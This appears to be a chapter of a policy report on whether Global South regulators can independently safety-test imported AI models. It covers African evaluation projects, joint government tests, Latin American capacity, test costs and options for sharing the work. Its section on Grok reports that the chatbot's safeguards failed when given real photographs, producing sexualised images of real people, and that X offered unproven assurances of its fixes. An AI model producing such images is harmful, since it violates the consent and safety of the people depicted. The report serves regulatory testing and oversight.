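A legal power to test an imported model is of little use to a regulator with nobody to write the prompts or read the responses. Many governments in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have only some of what a test needs:

- access to the model, ideally in the version that local people use
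- computing power, if the tester runs the model itself
- prompts in the local language
- trained raters who speak that language
- staff who stay long enough to repeat the test
- freedom to publish the results

Suppose Paraguay's regulator hires good Guarani speakers, writes 300 prompts and gets free credits from a developer to run them. If the credits expire before the developer releases its next version, the regulator can't tell whether that version is safer.

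### Who designs a test and who runs it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026 by researchers in Britain and South Africa, examines such arrangements under four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which means deciding which harms to test and how to score the responses, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models. Access covers the terms on which testers can use those models. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits the local setting, and independence concerns whether the testers can choose, run, publish and repeat it without anyone's approval.

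The team searched for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. It found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects.

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Governments' multilingual test | None |
| Others | Others | Two medical studies led from the US and Spain | Not assessed |
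| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in the governments' test of agents | Minimal |
| African team | Others | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Shared | InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | Not needed | A critique of a medical benchmark and a literature review | Only for the written analysis |

Designing a test never by itself made a team more than partly independent. For example, African researchers designed Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, but they accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' paid services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several of the researchers also worked for OpenAI. The team published its results, but the companies could have ended its access at any time.

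The finding is partly circular, as the team acknowledges, because the team's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. A project without infrastructure could hardly score high. The coding rules also affect the result. The team counts a charitable grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, but free credits from a cloud company as only partly controlled. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, depended on a grant. If the team had coded grants like credits, SAfriSenti would be the only project with full control of its infrastructure.

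The two most independent projects were Sunbird AI, which trained and tested its own speech recognition models, and SAfriSenti, which studied the sentiment of tweets in Southern African languages with models its researchers could adapt. Neither tested the safety of an imported chatbot, so their independence is weak evidence that a regulator could test a closed model from abroad as independently.

Computing power was a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips. The Spanish-led study tested software for reading fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African hospitals supplied the scans, but the team analyzed them in Spain. The team concludes that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

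### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

To check whether this pattern comes from African poverty or from the way countries share tests, the team also recorded what each government institute did in the joint pilot of November 2024 and the two joint exercises of 2025. This produced 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. Seven have no role listed because the report on the pilot names only the pilot's three leaders. In 13 of the other 22, the institute ran models.

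The leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, with no documented runs by Kenya or Canada. Canada translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did with Kiswahili. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone does not explain the division of work.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the test of agents, it contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the exercise. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. France also has no recorded model run in the earlier exercise, although it supplied a hacking benchmark.

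These records come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya may have run models that the reports leave out. It is also unclear from the reports whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, as they may have agreed to specialise in languages.

The lack of a documented right to repeat the tests also matters less for public models than for closed ones. Because the chatbots and prompts in the multilingual exercise are public, Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili part on rented computers without asking Singapore or the developers. It could not do the same with the closed model in the test of agents. According to the paper, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no publicly documented computing power dedicated to its work.

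None of the 12 African projects had documented access to a model before its release, or to the inner workings of a closed one. By contrast, the US government's AI safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Early access lets an institute report a problem while the developer can still delay the launch. Without it, the African projects could find problems only after people had started using the models.

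### Testing capacity in Latin America

No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute. Two Brazilian policy organisations have proposed one for Brazil, but the proposal has no legal mandate or budget. The closest equivalent to an official testing unit is inside ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that ANPD is building an AI centre to develop its own infrastructure and specialists. The agency has about 500 staff, and its technology unit grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September.

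Those 43 people also have other work, including research and a regulatory sandbox for AI. Three companies, working in medical diagnosis, transport and financial security, are taking part in the sandbox. The first round of tests began on 18 March 2026, and ANPD reports that it was limited to adjusting the companies' infrastructure. The sandbox gives staff practice with companies that cooperate, but testing a foreign chatbot whose developer objects would be harder.

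Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru have no known government unit for testing AI models. Their universities have some of the necessary skills. Most of the *SESGO* team works in Colombia, and researchers in Mexico and Peru work on machine translation for Indigenous languages such as Nahuatl and Quechua. Chile's national AI centre coordinates LatamGPT, an open model for the region, using computers at the Universidad de Tarapacá. Similar hardware could run safety tests on other open models. LatamGPT itself appears to have no published systematic safety evaluation.

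People who can test models are harder to keep than to find. Latin America's largest AI safety community, in Buenos Aires, has a couple of hundred members and publishes research, but much of that research comes from short events that rely on volunteers. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, one founded by Brazilians and the other based in Mexico City, have closed. A single US philanthropic funder provides much of the money for this work. A regulator that relied on such groups could lose its testers when a grant ended.

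### Three governments and Grok

In January 2026, several governments acted against Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The cases concern images more than language, but they show what authorities with limited access to an imported model could find out about it.

Indonesia's communications ministry announced on 7 January that Grok appeared to lack explicit safeguards, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Communication Ministry Probes Alleged Misuse of Grok AI for Obscene Content* (2026). A briefing from the parliament's research centre, DPR (2026), attributes this finding to monitoring. The ministry is not known to have tested the system. It blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X three days later. It began restoring access after X sent a written plan with stronger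 technical safeguards and limits on some features. ANTARA, Indonesia's news agency, reports that the ministry promised to verify the measures afterwards and to block Grok again if it found violations.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January (Fortune, 2026) and restricted access to Grok on 11 January. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, the regulator had documented repeated misuse, while X's safeguards depended largely on user reports. The regulator lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after X gave assurances at a meeting. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as relying on X's confirmation that the promised measures were in place. The regulator did not say what the measures were. The Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026) asked whether Philippine authorities would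 check the safeguards themselves before following Malaysia.

According to a technical note (ANPD, 2026), Brazil's regulator ANPD ran its own tests of the system between 9 and 16 January, using free versions at two web addresses. Press reports prompted the tests, which began before ANPD received the first formal complaint on 14 January. The testers used photographs of a colleague in their own unit and no images of children.

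The safeguards worked when the testers only named a person, but failed when they supplied a real photograph. Without a photograph, Grok produced an explicit image of the named person but blurred it, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. With one, it changed the person's clothes and placed them in a sexualised setting. A tester who tried only requests without a photograph might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

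ANPD could also compare its results with what X had told it in an earlier investigation. X had reported that its safety team considered the general risks minimal, and the measures it described covered only text.

The tests were enough to justify an investigation but can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The note does not give the number of requests or their language, so it can't show whether Grok was less safe in Portuguese than in English. It also doesn't specify which of the two addresses produced the altered photograph. One was grok.com, but there is no confirmation that the other belongs to the company, and X could dispute a result from a site run by someone else. A regulator can avoid this problem by recording the address, version, account type, exact request and time of every test.

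On 20 January, ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection agency told X to stop the generation of such images. X replied that it had taken action and, according to Firstpost, claimed to have deleted thousands of posts. On 11 February the three authorities rejected the response as insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), they did so because X had supplied no evidence that its measures worked and preliminary tests indicated that the images were still appearing. ANPD and the consumer agency gave X five business days to document its fixes, and the prosecutors required monthly reports.

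| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before acting | Monitoring | Documented misuse | Own tests, complaints and press reports |
| First measure | Block, 10 January | Block, 11 January | Joint recommendation, 20 January |
| Company's response | Written plan | Confirmation that measures were in place | Account of its measures, without proof |
| Authority's next step | Restored access, with checks to follow | Restored access and monitored compliance | Retested and issued orders |

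A complaint about a single harmful image can show that a safeguard fails. A drop in complaints is much weaker evidence that a repair works, because users may have given up reporting. Indonesia and Malaysia could reasonably block Grok without a formal test, but they had less basis for judging X's assurances when they restored access. Brazil ran tests, and the results gave it a reason to reject those assurances.

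But testing did not solve the problem. *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reports that an investigation found Grok still producing such images in June. *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that Brazilian authorities were still inspecting the safety mechanisms of AI platforms on 27 November. ANPD has also extended its monitoring of image-altering tools to app stores, whose operators know which of these apps reach the most people (ANPD, 2026).

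Other Brazilian authorities still rely on companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. Brazil's electoral rules required X to submit a compliance plan in August 2026, and its plan (X, 2026) covers both the social network and Grok. A regulator can learn from such a plan which safeguards to test, but not whether they work.

### What a small test would cost

Suppose a regulator wants to test one chatbot in one local language. The regulator translates 250 English prompts (150 harmful and 100 harmless) and pays local writers for another 150 harmful ones. It sends all 400 local-language prompts and the 250 English originals to the chatbot three times each, which produces 1,200 responses in the local language and 750 in English.

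The estimate below uses RTP-LX's pay rates of $19 to $54 an hour. The times, the engineer's pay and the price of the model are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write local prompts | 30 minutes each, with review | 75 | $1,425–4,050 |
| Translate and check prompts | 15 minutes each | 62.5 | $1,188–3,375 |
| Label local-language responses | Two raters, 3 minutes each | 120 | $2,280–6,480 |
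| Label English responses | One rater, 3 minutes each | 37.5 | $713–2,025 |
| Settle disagreements | 120 responses, 5 minutes each | 10 | $190–540 |
| Run the test and analyse results | One engineer at $50 an hour | 160 | $8,000 |
| Use the model | 1,000 tokens per response, $25 per million | – | $50 |
| **Total** | | **465** | **about $14,000–25,000** |

Repeating the test on a new version would cost about $5,000 to $11,000, because the prompts already exist and the engineer would need only a week. Testing five chatbots with the same prompts would cost about $35,000 to $69,000. These figures leave out office costs, legal advice and the time spent negotiating with a developer.

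The test would be large enough to find serious failures but not small gaps. If the chatbot gave unsafe responses to 10% of the 150 translated harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6% to 16%.

Using the model is the smallest expense. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from South Korea's AI safety institute and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reports that AI can cost up to five times as much to use in a low-resource language as in English. Even then, the model would cost no more than $250 in this example. A larger problem is that nobody can yet test models systematically in most low-resource languages, according to the same article. It proposes testing first whether a model can read the script and understand the language, then whether it can follow instructions, and finally whether it is safe. A regulator planning a test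 in Quechua could check comprehension first for a few hundred dollars.

The estimate does not cover tests of agents or of help with weapons, which would cost more.

### Four ways to fill the gaps

**Foreign results.** A regulator can rely on tests another government has already run. This costs almost nothing, and for weapons risks a small country may have no better option. It works best for a model that anyone can download, because testers in Madrid and Lima can run identical files. But a company can vary a hosted product by country. X said in January that it would block Grok from creating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal, according to a statement carried by LexisNexis. A test in a country without such a law could therefore find different safeguards from those users in Malaysia have.

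**Guaranteed access.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that developers offer renewable access for several years, including access to a model's inner workings where a test requires it. The programmes that the African projects used fall well short. None renewed automatically, and the commercial ones do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. But a small country has little leverage to secure better access, and a company that knows which account belongs to the regulator could treat it differently. Regulators should therefore also test through ordinary accounts, including paid ones. X has restricted image creation through its Grok account to paying subscribers, so repeating ANPD's tests on free versions alone could miss what those subscribers can do.

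**Shared regional testing.** Spanish-speaking countries could test models together, dividing the cost of prompts and recruiting raters for several varieties of Spanish. One well-equipped country could end up running everything, as happened in the governments' joint tests. To prevent this, the same team recommends that each participant lead at least one category of harm, receive direct access to the models and computing power, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. These conditions would make the project slower and more expensive. A regional body would also struggle to respond as quickly as ANPD did to Grok, so each country would still need a few people who could run a basic test themselves.

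**Paid third parties.** A regulator without engineers can hire a university or a company. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, identifies five ANPD contracts of R$82,846.72 each, arranged through UNDP, for studies on AI and related subjects. At an assumed 5.5 reais to the dollar, each is worth about $15,000, close to the low end of the estimate for a small test. Queiroz objects that the studies concern the agency's own core duties and that candidates needed a doctorate, which could be in an unrelated field. Contractors take their experience when they leave, and some may sell services to the developers they are testing. A contract can reduce these problems by requiring the tester to disclose its clients and hand over the prompts, labels and code. The regulator's staff should also take part, as they do in ANPD's sandbox, where the team responsible for regulatory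 tests attends all the technical team's meetings.
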